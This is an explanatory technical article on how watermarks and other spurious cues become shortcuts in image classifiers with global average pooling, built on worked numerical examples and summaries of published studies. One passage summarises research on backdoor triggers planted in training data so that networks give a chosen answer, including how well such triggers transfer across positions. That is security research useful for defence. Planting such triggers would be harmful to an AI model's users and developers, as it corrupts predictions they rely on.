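# Watermarks and other spurious cues in image classifiers that use global average pooling

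## What a spurious cue is and how average pooling classifies an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, and it can choose the right class for the wrong reason. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) show a photograph of a pencil sharpener that a classifier labels "carton" once a half-transparent line of Chinese characters is added across it. Many of the carton photographs in ImageNet, the large labelled collection used to train the classifier, carry similar text, so it had learned to treat the text as evidence of a carton.

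Such text is a *spurious cue*, or *shortcut*, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Cardboard, flaps and a box shape are *core features*, which belong to the object itself and still predict the label when the spurious cue is gone. *Watermark* here means text or a logo laid over a photograph, not the hidden marks, also called watermarks, that developers use to prove who owns a model.

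Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label, but it is spurious because the task concerns the bird. If the task were to name the habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird spurious. The link between waterbirds and water exists in nature. Other links arise only from how the images were collected, for example when every waterbird picture happens to carry the same photographer's signature. Watermarks nearly always enter a dataset this way. Collection also affects how ImageNet shows the tench, a large fish that tends to appear held up by the person who caught it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features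 models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, found networks that often identified the tench by fingers against a greenish background.

Statisticians use "spurious" differently, to describe a correlation that is not causal but comes from chance or from a third variable that drives both of the others. For example, the moon affects both the brightness of the night and the height of the tide, so one predicts the other quite well without causing it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 65 machine-learning papers and found very few that relied on the causal definition. Most judged a correlation by practical criteria, such as whether it is relevant to the task or holds up on new data.

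In causal analysis, the third variable is called a *confounder*. Machine-learning papers often use the word more loosely for the cue itself, as in *planted confound*, a cue that an experimenter adds to the images of one class to know in advance what the model could learn.

### Why training does not favour the object

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, its *weights*, to make the average error on the labelled images small. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x_i$ the $i$-th of $n$ training images, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training lowers

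$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

This formula depends only on predictions and labels. Suppose every carton photograph in the training set had text across it and no other photograph did. A classifier that detects cardboard and one that detects text could then give identical answers on all $n$ images, and so have the same $R$. Bell and Wang make the stronger general claim that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that the developer has limited control over which of them the optimisation finds.

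According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, training tends to make a model rely on whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy. A watermark looks much the same from picture to picture, while cartons may be open, closed, stacked or half out of frame, so the watermark can easily be the better predictor.

In real collections, unlike in the example, a cue usually covers only part of a class. The cue and the object then both help to lower the error, and the network learns both, as Chew and Wang (2026) observed in *Deep Attention Reweighting* in networks they trained on images with a core half and a spurious half. The exceptions do not necessarily make the network rely on the object, because a large enough network may memorise the few cartons without text.

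### From pixels to class scores

The classifiers in this report are convolutional networks. Their input is a grid of pixels, typically 224 by 224, with three colour values each. The first layer slides small *filters* over the grid. A filter is a block of weights, often 3 by 3. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

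Suppose a 3×3 filter for a single colour has weights of −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the response is 0. If the right column of the patch is one unit brighter than the left, the response is 3. This filter detects edges that run from dark on the left to light on the right. The network learns such weights during training rather than getting them from a programmer.

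One filter's responses across the image form a grid called a *feature map*, and each filter supplies one *channel*. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter responds to a stroke of lettering in a corner just as it does in the centre. Later layers take the feature maps as input and combine edges into letters, textures and parts of objects. Some layers also move across the grid in steps of two, which halves its width. ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), ends with 2,048 feature maps of only 7 by 7 cells.

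The *receptive field* of a cell is the region of the image that can influence it. Two stacked layers of 3 by 3 filters give a receptive field of 5 by 5, and three give 7 by 7, as Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, point out. For a plain stack of $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and moves in steps of $s_l$, the article *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width

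$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

Each layer with a stride of two therefore doubles the number of pixels that every later layer adds to the receptive field, which soon becomes wider than the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) list a receptive field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 in *receptive field*, the software library that accompanies their article. This is more than twice the width of the network's usual input.

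In theory, then, any cell of the final grid can respond to any part of the photograph. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that in many cases a pixel's influence on a cell follows a bell curve, strongest at the centre of the area the cell covers, so only a fraction of that area has much effect. A cell therefore mostly reflects the part of the image beneath it, though other parts can also affect it.

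What remains is to turn 2,048 small grids into one score per class. *Global average pooling* (GAP) replaces each final feature map by its mean over all positions. If $f_k(i,j)$ is the response of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the *pooled feature* is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j).$$

The last layer, the *linear head*, holds a weight $w_{ck}$ for every pair of class $c$ and channel $k$, and a constant $b_c$ for every class. It gives each class a weighted sum of the pooled features, the class's *logit*:

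$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\, p_k .$$

The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, $P_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}$, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because the ratio of two probabilities is $P_a/P_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$. A feature that adds 1 to the logit for "carton" and nothing to the others multiplies the odds of "carton" against any other class by $e \approx 2.7$, regardless of what else is in the image.

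### The image's logit is a mean of local logits

One can also apply the linear head to a single cell, before any averaging. This gives a local logit,

$$z_c(i,j) = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\, f_k(i,j),$$

and the grid of local logits for all positions is the *class-score map*, which some papers call a dense readout. The image's logit is exactly the mean of the local ones:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\Big(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j)\Big)$$

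$$\phantom{z_c} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\Big(b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\, f_k(i,j)\Big) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} z_c(i,j).$$

The second line is exact, because it only swaps the order of two finite sums and uses the fact that the mean of a constant is that constant. In ResNet-50, each of the 49 cells contributes 1/49 of its local logit to the total, regardless of its position or the image content beneath it.

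*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) treats the identity as a case of multiple-instance learning, where a label applies to a whole bag of items and no one marks which item is responsible for it. The label "carton" likewise applies to all 49 cells together, without distinguishing the cells over the box from those over the text.

The identity holds only if the head is linear. If another layer between the pooling and the logits sets negative totals to zero, the swap in the proof is no longer allowed. The identity also holds only for logits, not for probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and two cells, and the first class's logit is higher by 4 in one cell and equal to the second's in the other. The mean difference is 2, which gives the first class a probability of 0.88, whereas averaging the two cells' own probabilities, 0.98 and 0.50, would give 0.74.

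The class score divides exactly among cells, but not among places in the photograph, because the cells' receptive fields are wide and overlap. Brendel and Bethge avoided this problem with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which many 3 by 3 filters are reduced to 1 by 1 so that each cell depends on only one small patch. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet test images. Many ImageNet images can therefore be classified from small local features, regardless of how they are arranged, and a few printed characters are a feature of this kind.

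### Where average pooling came from

Earlier networks did not average their feature maps. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and the VGG networks of Simonyan and Zisserman put all the cells of the final feature maps into one long list and pass it through *fully connected* layers, in which every input has its own weight to every output. The survey *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) reports that most networks of this type have two to four such layers.

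Fully connected layers use many parameters. The convolutional part of VGG-16 ends with 512 maps of 7 by 7 cells, or 25,088 numbers, and the first fully connected layer links each of them to 4,096 units. The layer-by-layer count in the master's thesis *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016) shows that this layer has 102.8 million of the network's 138.4 million parameters. Average pooling and a linear head on the same maps would need 513,000 parameters for all 1,000 classes.

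*Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed GAP as a replacement for fully connected layers. Its main criticism of those layers was that they overfit, meaning that they fit peculiarities of the training images that do not carry over to new ones. GAP has no parameters to fit. It also discards the position of a response, which makes the output less sensitive to shifts of the object within the frame. A fully connected layer has separate weights for each cell, so it can score lettering in the bottom left corner differently from the same lettering in the middle.

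"Network in Network" compared global average pooling with a fully connected layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the rest of the network the same. The fully connected version misclassified 11.59% of the test images. Adding dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, lowered this to 10.88%. The version with global average pooling misclassified 10.41%. The gain is modest, and the saving in parameters probably contributed as much to the method's later adoption.

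In that first design, the last layer produced one feature map per class, and the averages went straight into the softmax. ResNet puts a linear head between the averages and the softmax, and this arrangement became common. Karjauv applies the identity above to ResNet-50, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt, and to Swin and MaxViT, which use transformer attention.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the use of GAP for explanation. Its method, *class activation mapping*, applies the linear head's weights for one class to each cell of the final feature maps, then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. This is the class-score map for that class, except that the constant $b_c$ is set to zero and a sum replaces the mean. It is also an early example of an *attribution map*, a heatmap of how much each part of an image contributed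 to a prediction.

The original AlexNet and VGG did not allow this, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers with a convolutional layer and GAP, then retrained the networks. VGG's top-1 error on ImageNet rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

They also compared GAP with max pooling, which keeps only the highest response in each map. The two classified about equally well, with error rates of 35.0% for GAP and 35.6% for max pooling, but GAP was better at locating the object. They explain that the maximum depends on only one informative region, whereas the mean rises with each one the network finds, so training with GAP encourages the network to find them all. They meant parts of the object, but the same argument applies to a watermark, which is another region that raises the mean.

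### Overall and per-class accuracy

*Overall accuracy* is the share of all test images that a classifier labels correctly. *Per-class accuracy*, or recall, is the share of one class's test images that it labels correctly. When all classes have equally many test images, overall accuracy is the mean of the per-class accuracies. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so a single class has little effect on overall accuracy. Li and colleagues report that ResNet-50 has 76% accuracy overall and 48% on cartons. Raising the carton figure to 76% would raise overall accuracy by less than 0.03 of a percentage point.

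Both numbers are calculated without regard to whether an image contains the cue. One way to account for the cue is to group test images by both label and cue, as the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) does in its formal definition of a spurious correlation. *Minority-group accuracy* is the accuracy on images that break the usual pairing, such as cartons without text. The other way is to test the same images twice, once unaltered (the *clean* test set) and once with the watermark added (the *watermarked* test set). Since only the watermark differs, any change in the classifier's answers comes from it.

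## How a watermark passes through average pooling in a small network

This example uses invented round numbers to show what average pooling does to a watermark in a small network.

Take a final grid of 8 by 8 cells and two channels. The watermark channel gives 16 on the 4 cells over the mark and 0 on the other 60. The object channel responds to some surface feature, such as cardboard, and gives 2 on 32 cells. Half the grid is a realistic area for an object: Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found that the boxes drawn around objects in ImageNet photographs cover about half the image on average. The pooled features are

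$$p_{\text{mark}} = \frac{4 \times 16}{64} = 1, \qquad p_{\text{object}} = \frac{32 \times 2}{64} = 1 .$$

A feature with response $s$ on $n$ of $N$ cells pools to $sn/N$, so the pooled value depends only on the product of response and area. The watermark covers an eighth of the object's area but produces eight times the response, so the linear head receives the same value from both channels.

Averaging dilutes a small mark. The watermark channel drops from 16 to 1, while the object channel drops only from 2 to 1. If the watermark channel also responded with 2, it would pool to 0.125, and the head would need a weight eight times as large to give the mark the same effect on the logit. But the network doesn't cap responses at 2. A filter responds strongly where the patch closely matches its weights, and a logo that never changes can match closely every time.

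Dilution also occurs in full-size networks. Karjauv tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to misclassify. The network classified 7.2% of the photographs correctly, but in 38.9% the right class had the highest local logit in at least one cell. Part of this gap arises because each photograph has dozens of cells and only one has to be correct. But the gap is also consistent with dilution, in which many cells with weak evidence for another class outweigh a few cells with good evidence for the right one. A watermark can determine the prediction only if its response is strong enough to outweigh the other cells.

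### Max pooling and flattened heads

Max pooling would pass on 16 for the mark and 2 for the object. Area does not affect the maximum, so a mark on a single cell would still give 16, whereas average pooling would give 0.25. If copies of the mark filled the whole grid, as on some stock photographs, the average would rise from 1 to 16 and the maximum would stay at 16.

A flattened head, the fully connected design used in AlexNet and VGG, has a separate weight for every cell of every channel. Reduced to a single layer, it would have 128 weights per class for the two channels in the example, compared with two weights per class for the GAP head. GAP with a linear head is the special case in which all 64 weights of channel $k$ equal $w_k/64$. A flattened head can therefore reproduce any shortcut that a GAP head can learn, and it can also learn shortcuts that a GAP head can't, such as counting the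 mark only when it is in the bottom right corner.

Some pooling methods fall between the mean and the maximum. *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), a study of tiny objects in large images, compares both with logsumexp, a smooth approximation to the maximum, and with attention pooling, which rescales the cells before averaging them. The network learns the scaling factors from the same labels as its other parameters, so if a watermark predicts the label, training can raise the factors for the watermark's cells just as it can for the object's.

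### One step of training

So far the head has had no reason to use either channel. Training supplies the reason through the *gradient*, which measures how the loss changes when a weight changes. The usual loss for classifiers is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. With the softmax written out, it is

$$\ell = -\log P_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{c} e^{z_c}.$$

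Its derivative with respect to the logit $z_c$ is $P_c - y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The logit contains the term $w_{ck}\,p_k$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{ck}} = (P_c - y_c)\, p_k .$$

The gradient is the predicted probability minus the label, times the pooled feature. Training moves the weight in the opposite direction. A channel that does not activate anywhere in an image has $p_k = 0$, so that image does not change the channel's weight.

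Suppose the network distinguishes cartons from one other class, and all the head's weights start at zero, so every image gets a probability of 0.5 for each class. Ten images show cartons. All ten carry the mark, but the object channel responds in only six, because the other four cartons are crushed, cropped or facing away. Each carton image has $P_c - y_c = -0.5$ for the carton class. The average push on the two weights is

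$$\text{mark: } \frac{10 \times 0.5 \times 1}{10} = 0.5, \qquad \text{object: } \frac{6 \times 0.5 \times 1}{10} = 0.3 .$$

The ten images of the other class have neither feature, so they add nothing to these weights. In this first step, their effect on the constants $b_c$ cancels the effect of the carton images.

After one step of size 1, the carton weights are 0.5 for the mark and 0.3 for the object, and the other class's weights are the negatives of these. A photograph with both features gets a carton probability of 0.83, one with only the mark gets 0.73, and one with only the object gets 0.65.

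The next step widens the gap. In the six images with both features the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.17, and in the four with only the mark it has fallen to 0.27. The new pushes are

$$\text{mark: } \frac{6 \times 0.17 + 4 \times 0.27}{10} \approx 0.21, \qquad \text{object: } \frac{6 \times 0.17}{10} \approx 0.10 .$$

The ratio was 5 to 3 and is now about 2 to 1. The mark has already reduced the error on the images from which the network could have learned about cardboard, and the largest remaining errors among the cartons are on images where the mark is the only available cue. The images of the other class still have an error of 0.5, so the second step also lowers the constant for "carton" by about 0.29 and raises the constant for the other class by the same amount. Even so, a photograph of the other class would now get a probability of 0.70 for "carton" with the mark added and 0.36 without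 it.

The same step gives different results with other heads. Let $q$ be the sum of the errors on the images that contain the feature, divided by ten, the total number of images. It is 0.5 for the mark and 0.3 for the object. If the mark and the object stay in the same cells from image to image, a step of size 1 raises a feature's contribution to the carton logit by the following amounts.

| Head | Contribution after one step | Mark | Object | Mark ÷ object |
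|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling | $q\,(sn/64)^2$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Flattened, one layer | $q\,s^2 n$ | 512 | 38.4 | 13 |
| Max pooling | $q\,s^2$ | 128 | 1.2 | 107 |

The last column matters more than the absolute sizes, since a developer would choose a smaller step where the numbers are large. In that column, GAP favours the mark least, and this does not depend on the responses chosen. Compared with GAP, a flattened head multiplies the mark's advantage by the ratio of the object's area to the mark's, here 8, and max pooling multiplies it by the square of that ratio, here 64. For a cue larger than the object, such as a background, the order reverses and GAP favours the cue most.

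The comparison in the table changes if the mark moves between images. Suppose it appears equally often in each of the 16 blocks of four cells that make up the grid. Each weight in the flattened head then receives input from the mark in one image out of 16, and the contribution falls from 512 to 32. Under GAP it remains 0.5 because every image updates the same weight wherever the mark is, so in this respect averaging helps the network learn the watermark.

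The description above covers the first training steps of a classifier head with two fixed input channels. In a real network, the filters change as the head trains, normalisation layers rescale the feature maps, and a single channel may respond to both the object and the cue.

### What a small network adds

The channels themselves depend on how much of the image each cell covers. Suppose the network gets from a 64 by 64 image to its 8 by 8 grid through three layers of 3 by 3 filters, each with a stride of two. The formula for the receptive field gives

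$$r = 1 + 2 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 + 2 \times 4 = 15 .$$

Each cell thus depends on a square of 15 by 15 pixels, about 5% of the image. The mark in the example occupies roughly 16 by 16 pixels, so one cell can cover most of it. An object that fills half the image is about 45 pixels wide, so each cell can respond only to part of it, such as an edge, a corner or a patch of surface. After the last layer, the network can only add these responses up. Brendel and Bethge give the example of five separate wheels, which would score higher as a bicycle than a real bicycle does.

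The BagNets of 2019 are the classic measurement of how well a network can classify images by summing evidence from small patches. Even when each cell depended on a patch of only 17 by 17 pixels, just over half a percent of the image's area, the correct class was among the top five for 80.5% of ImageNet test images. That is about the level of AlexNet and some seven points below the figure for patches of 33 by 33 pixels. The networks recognised book jackets mainly by the text on the cover and confused them with other printed text, such as that on T-shirts and websites. They classified one photograph of a miniskirt with prominent letters as a book jacket. Cover text occurs naturally and is arguably a core feature of a book jacket, but a network that sums evidence from small patches has little means of distinguishing a title from a watermark.

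BagNets have small receptive fields, but they are as deep as ResNet-50 and have 2,048 final channels, so they can distinguish many kinds of patch. A network with a few dozen channels distinguishes patches more crudely. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) found that networks with small effective receptive fields, limited to simple and fine-grained features, needed larger pieces of an image to recognise the object, because each feature was less specific. This weakness matters less for a watermark, because even a small piece of one can be distinctive.

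Ordinary networks are less local than BagNets, to varying degrees. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures that kept local patterns but not their overall arrangement, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked separate parts of an image and found that parts more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted in VGG-16 but interacted more strongly in deeper and more accurate networks. The feature-scrambling study describes a continuous range, from networks that rely on local features alone to networks that depend heavily on spatial relations, and where a network falls depends largely on the dataset. Even a deep network may start out local. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that common random starting weights give some deep networks a small effective receptive field, which grows during training.

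*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. This disputes what was for years the standard summary of such findings, that the networks classify by texture. Earlier tests had forced networks to choose between conflicting shape and texture, while this study suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time. Modern training methods and newer architectures such as ConvNeXt substantially reduced the reliance on local shape. The result changes little for watermarks, since a letter or a logo is a local shape.

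### Why networks take up the easy cue

Small receptive fields explain why the network can detect a watermark. Whether it relies on the watermark also depends on how the mark competes with other cues, which several groups have studied in experiments where they controlled the cues.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on images where several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks still favoured some cues, generally simple ones such as colour. Scimeca and colleagues argue that this happens because many more weight settings implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

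A network can rely more on a simple cue than on one that predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the image. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape predicted the class. When each colour indicated the correct class 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, and this bias grew with the difference in size. At a size ratio of four, it relied on the larger shape more than an optimal classifier would, even when that shape's colour was less predictive.

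By this measure a watermark starts at a disadvantage, because it is small. What it has in its favour is sameness, which Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested directly. They treat learning as compression. A rule costs a fixed number of bits $L$ to describe, plus $D$ extra bits for every label that it predicts imperfectly, so for $N$ training images the total is $L + ND$. A rule that uses the watermark becomes cheaper than one that uses only the object once

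$$N > \frac{L_{\text{mark}} - L_{\text{object}}}{D_{\text{object}} - D_{\text{mark}}},$$

provided the watermark rule takes more bits to describe and predicts better. If it needs 3,000 bits more and saves 0.1 bits per label, to take invented numbers, the switch comes at 30,000 images.

Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, which the networks had to sort into low and high. The rightmost column of pixels held a watermark from a bank of random patterns. The more patterns the bank contained, the more training images the networks needed before they switched from the digit to the watermark. Across all the experiments, including some where the competing cue was colour, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. A real logo corresponds to a bank with one pattern, the case that needs the fewest training images. The result also qualifies the usual advice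 to collect more data. More images helped the networks stop using a simple cue that predicted less well than the digit, but also let them learn a complicated watermark that predicted better.

The order in which a network learns its cues matters too. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a two-layer network whose inputs are $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, so neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts anything alone, and the network has to combine them. A third number, $x_3$, is the spurious cue and equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The weights on $x_3$ grow first, and exponentially fast. Once they are large, the network classifies most examples with a wide margin, so the gradients shrink and the combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ stays suppressed. The second training step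 in the carton example has the same effect, but much weaker.

If $\lambda$ shrinks fast enough as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the cue agrees with the label and 0% where it does not, even after enough training to learn the true rule if the cue were absent. When $\lambda$ stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule as well, without forgetting the cue. Most watermarks are probably closer to this milder case, since they rarely cover an entire class. Coverage still matters, though. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports experiments in which a shortcut became easier to learn as its correlation with the true label rose.

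Deeper networks also learn shortcuts. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments with fully connected networks, purely linear networks relied little on the more available cue. A single nonlinear layer was enough to produce this reliance, and extra layers increased it. A shallow convolutional network is limited to local patterns, which suits detecting a watermark. A deeper one could represent the whole object, but that alone does not make it safer.

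### Permitting a shortcut and causing it

Three claims about global average pooling (GAP) are easy to confuse: that it allows a classifier to use the watermark as a shortcut, that it causes the classifier to do so, and that it makes the shortcut work wherever the watermark appears in the image.

The worked example shows that GAP permits the shortcut. Four cells can contribute as much to a logit as 32, and the head receives no information about which cells the contribution came from. Max pooling and flattened heads also permit the shortcut.

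In the example, the shortcut depends on the data rather than the pooling, so the example does not support the claim that GAP causes it. If the mark also appears on the ten images of the other class, the push on the mark's carton weight becomes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, with the pooling layer unchanged. The networks in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof and in many of Hermann and colleagues' experiments have no pooling layer, and they learn shortcuts readily.

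The closest thing to a direct comparison is a security study, *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling* (Koffas, Picek and Conti, 2022), which tested planted triggers. A trigger is a spurious cue that someone deliberately hides in a few training examples so that the network later gives a chosen answer whenever the cue appears. The study built each network in two versions, one with GAP and one with a flattened layer, for sound, text and images. The larger network for spoken words learned the trigger in both versions. When a smaller one had to recognise 30 different words, its GAP version did not learn the trigger at all. GAP had cut that network's parameters by 92%, from 321,962 to 25,962, and Koffas and colleagues attribute the failure to the lost capacity. Because pooling and size changed together, the comparison cannot show which of them caused the failure. It does show that GAP is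 neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to learn a planted cue.

A weaker version of the causal claim remains open. *Needles in Haystacks* points out that under max pooling, each channel's gradient passes back only through the position with the highest response. Under GAP, it reaches every cell equally, including cells over the background or the mark. Karjauv argues that training with GAP can therefore spread the credit for a label over object, parts and context. This is plausible, but Karjauv did not train the same networks with other kinds of pooling to see whether they relied less on context. The arithmetic above suggests that max pooling would do worse with a small, strong mark.

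### Whether a mark works anywhere in the image

A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so when the watermark moves, the layer's responses to it move too. This doesn't change the pooled value, because a mean doesn't depend on how the numbers are arranged. In the example, the feature map averages 1 whether the four cells with value 16 are in the corner or the centre.

The weak step is the assumption that the responses move unchanged. With a total stride of eight pixels, this holds at best for shifts that are multiples of eight pixels; after other shifts, the filters are applied at different offsets relative to the mark. Measurements on whole photographs show that such effects matter. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) shifted test images by up to eight pixels in each direction and counted how often the prediction of a ResNet-18,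 which uses GAP, stayed the same. It did so 89.5% of the time on ImageNet and 70.1% of the time on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

The border of the image is a second source of trouble. Before each layer, most networks add a rim of zeros, called *padding*, so that the filters can be centred on the outermost pixels. Suppose a filter of width 3 with the weights 0, 0, 1 is applied to a row of pixels. It responds wherever the pixel immediately to the right of its centre is bright. A bright pixel in the middle of the row produces one response of 1, but a bright pixel at the far left produces none, because the filter's centre would have to lie outside the image. The pooled value therefore depends on whether the pixel was at the left edge.

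Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that networks learn to use a pattern's position in the image. A single layer with one 5 by 5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling perfectly classified whether a patch was in the top left or the bottom right corner. In a second experiment, a four-layer network was trained to classify whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one. In the training images, one arrangement always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. The network scored 99.8% on test images that kept these positions and 8.4% on images that swapped them. It had learned the blocks' vertical position rather than their order, so position was the spurious cue. With wider padding, which lets every filter weight pass over every pixel, the score was 89.7% in both tests.

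The border's influence extends further in networks with larger receptive fields. Kayhan and van Gemert added increasingly wide black margins around their images. A ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart at 128 pixels from the border, which is further than any pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is from the edge. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches could not do this far from the border. In the small network, which has 15-pixel receptive fields, only cells at the edge of the grid touch the padding. A small network should therefore come closer to the ideal than a large one, except for marks near the border, where many watermarks are.

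These experiments used max pooling or examined the layers before it, but information about position also survives averaging. Islam and colleagues placed small photographs on a black grid and trained a ResNet-18, with GAP as its last operation, to identify the square each photograph occupied. Its accuracy was 100% on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7. GAP removes the position within each feature map, but the network can use one channel for things at the top left and another for things at the bottom right, and averaging preserves which channel responded. When they shuffled the channels after pooling, accuracy on the 7 by 7 grid fell to 21.4%. A head could likewise give a large weight to a channel that responds to lettering near the lower edge and none to lettering elsewhere.

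Studies disagree somewhat about where the position information comes from. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) identifies zero padding as the key source, because VGG networks without it did much worse at tasks that depend on position. But Islam and colleagues still got their 100% when they filled the rim with mirrored or repeated pixels, so replacing the zeros is evidently not enough to remove the information. Their network was explicitly trained to predict location, however, so the result shows what a GAP network can encode but not how much of it an ordinary classifier uses.

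Koffas and colleagues tested whether a cue learned in one place works in another, which matters for watermarks. They trained with the trigger in one of three positions and tested it in all three. In the larger sound network, the trigger worked in other positions only with GAP. In one of the text networks, GAP made the trigger almost equally effective in every position, but it never worked more than 65% of the time. On CIFAR-10 images, the trigger worked at least 90% of the time in its training position. GAP helped only slightly in other positions, where the success rate reached about 33% in three cases. Putting the trigger on many more training images did not raise that rate notably. Koffas and colleagues suggest that the convolutional layers had already discarded the spatial information, but that would seem to make the trigger work everywhere. Position-specific channels of the kind that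 Islam and colleagues found are a likelier explanation. However, each network was trained with the trigger in only one position, and a watermark that appears in varying places during training may well work better in new ones.

Fatima and colleagues tested the effects of an object's position and size separately. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with plausible background. They then pasted each object at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, onto its own background or one from another photograph. The smallest objects covered 4/64 of the image, the same share as the watermark in the worked example, and the others covered 9/64 and 16/64. The table shows the accuracy in percent of two ResNet-50 networks, one with plain training and one trained with a modern recipe that crops, mixes and partly erases the training images.

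| Training | Object size (pixels) | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56 × 56 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Plain | 84 × 84 | 56.5 | 52.5 | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| Plain | 112 × 112 | 65.9 | 64.2 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| Modern recipe | 56 × 56 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| Modern recipe | 84 × 84 | 65.7 | 58.5 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
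| Modern recipe | 112 × 112 | 72.9 | 68.2 | 45.1 | 36.4 |

Size has a much larger effect, which we would expect if the evidence for an object shrinks with its area while the evidence from the background grows. Pooling is probably not the only reason, because a shrunken object also loses detail, and a vision transformer showed a similar pattern.

The effect of position depends on the training. Moving a large object from the centre to the corner of an unfamiliar background made no difference to the network with plain training, but it lowered the accuracy of the network trained with the modern recipe by almost nine points, even though that network did better on ordinary test images (80.3% against 76.1%). Both networks end in the same pooling layer, so the layer alone does not determine whether position matters. Fatima and colleagues moved objects, not watermarks. The only reliable way to check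 a particular watermark is to add it to the same test images in several places and compare the predictions.

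## How per-class accuracy exposes or hides a watermark

Suppose the small network now has to distinguish ten classes, and nearly every carton in its training set carried the mark while no other image did. The test set contains 100 images of each class, all without the mark. All results in this example are invented. The network labels 90% of the images correctly in each of nine classes, but only 20% of the cartons. Its overall accuracy is

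$$\frac{9 \times 90 + 20}{10} = 83\%.$$

If accuracy on cartons had also been 90%, overall accuracy would be 90%, so misclassifying four cartons out of five lowers it by only seven points. When accuracy falls by $d$ points on a class that supplies $n_c$ of the $n$ test images, overall accuracy falls by $d\,n_c/n$ points. ResNet-50 gets 48% of cartons right, 28 points below its overall accuracy. That gap amounts to 14 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and lowers overall accuracy by 0.028 points, which rounding to one decimal place can hide.

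A list of accuracies by class makes the cartons stand out immediately, but gives no reason for their low score.

### The four-way test

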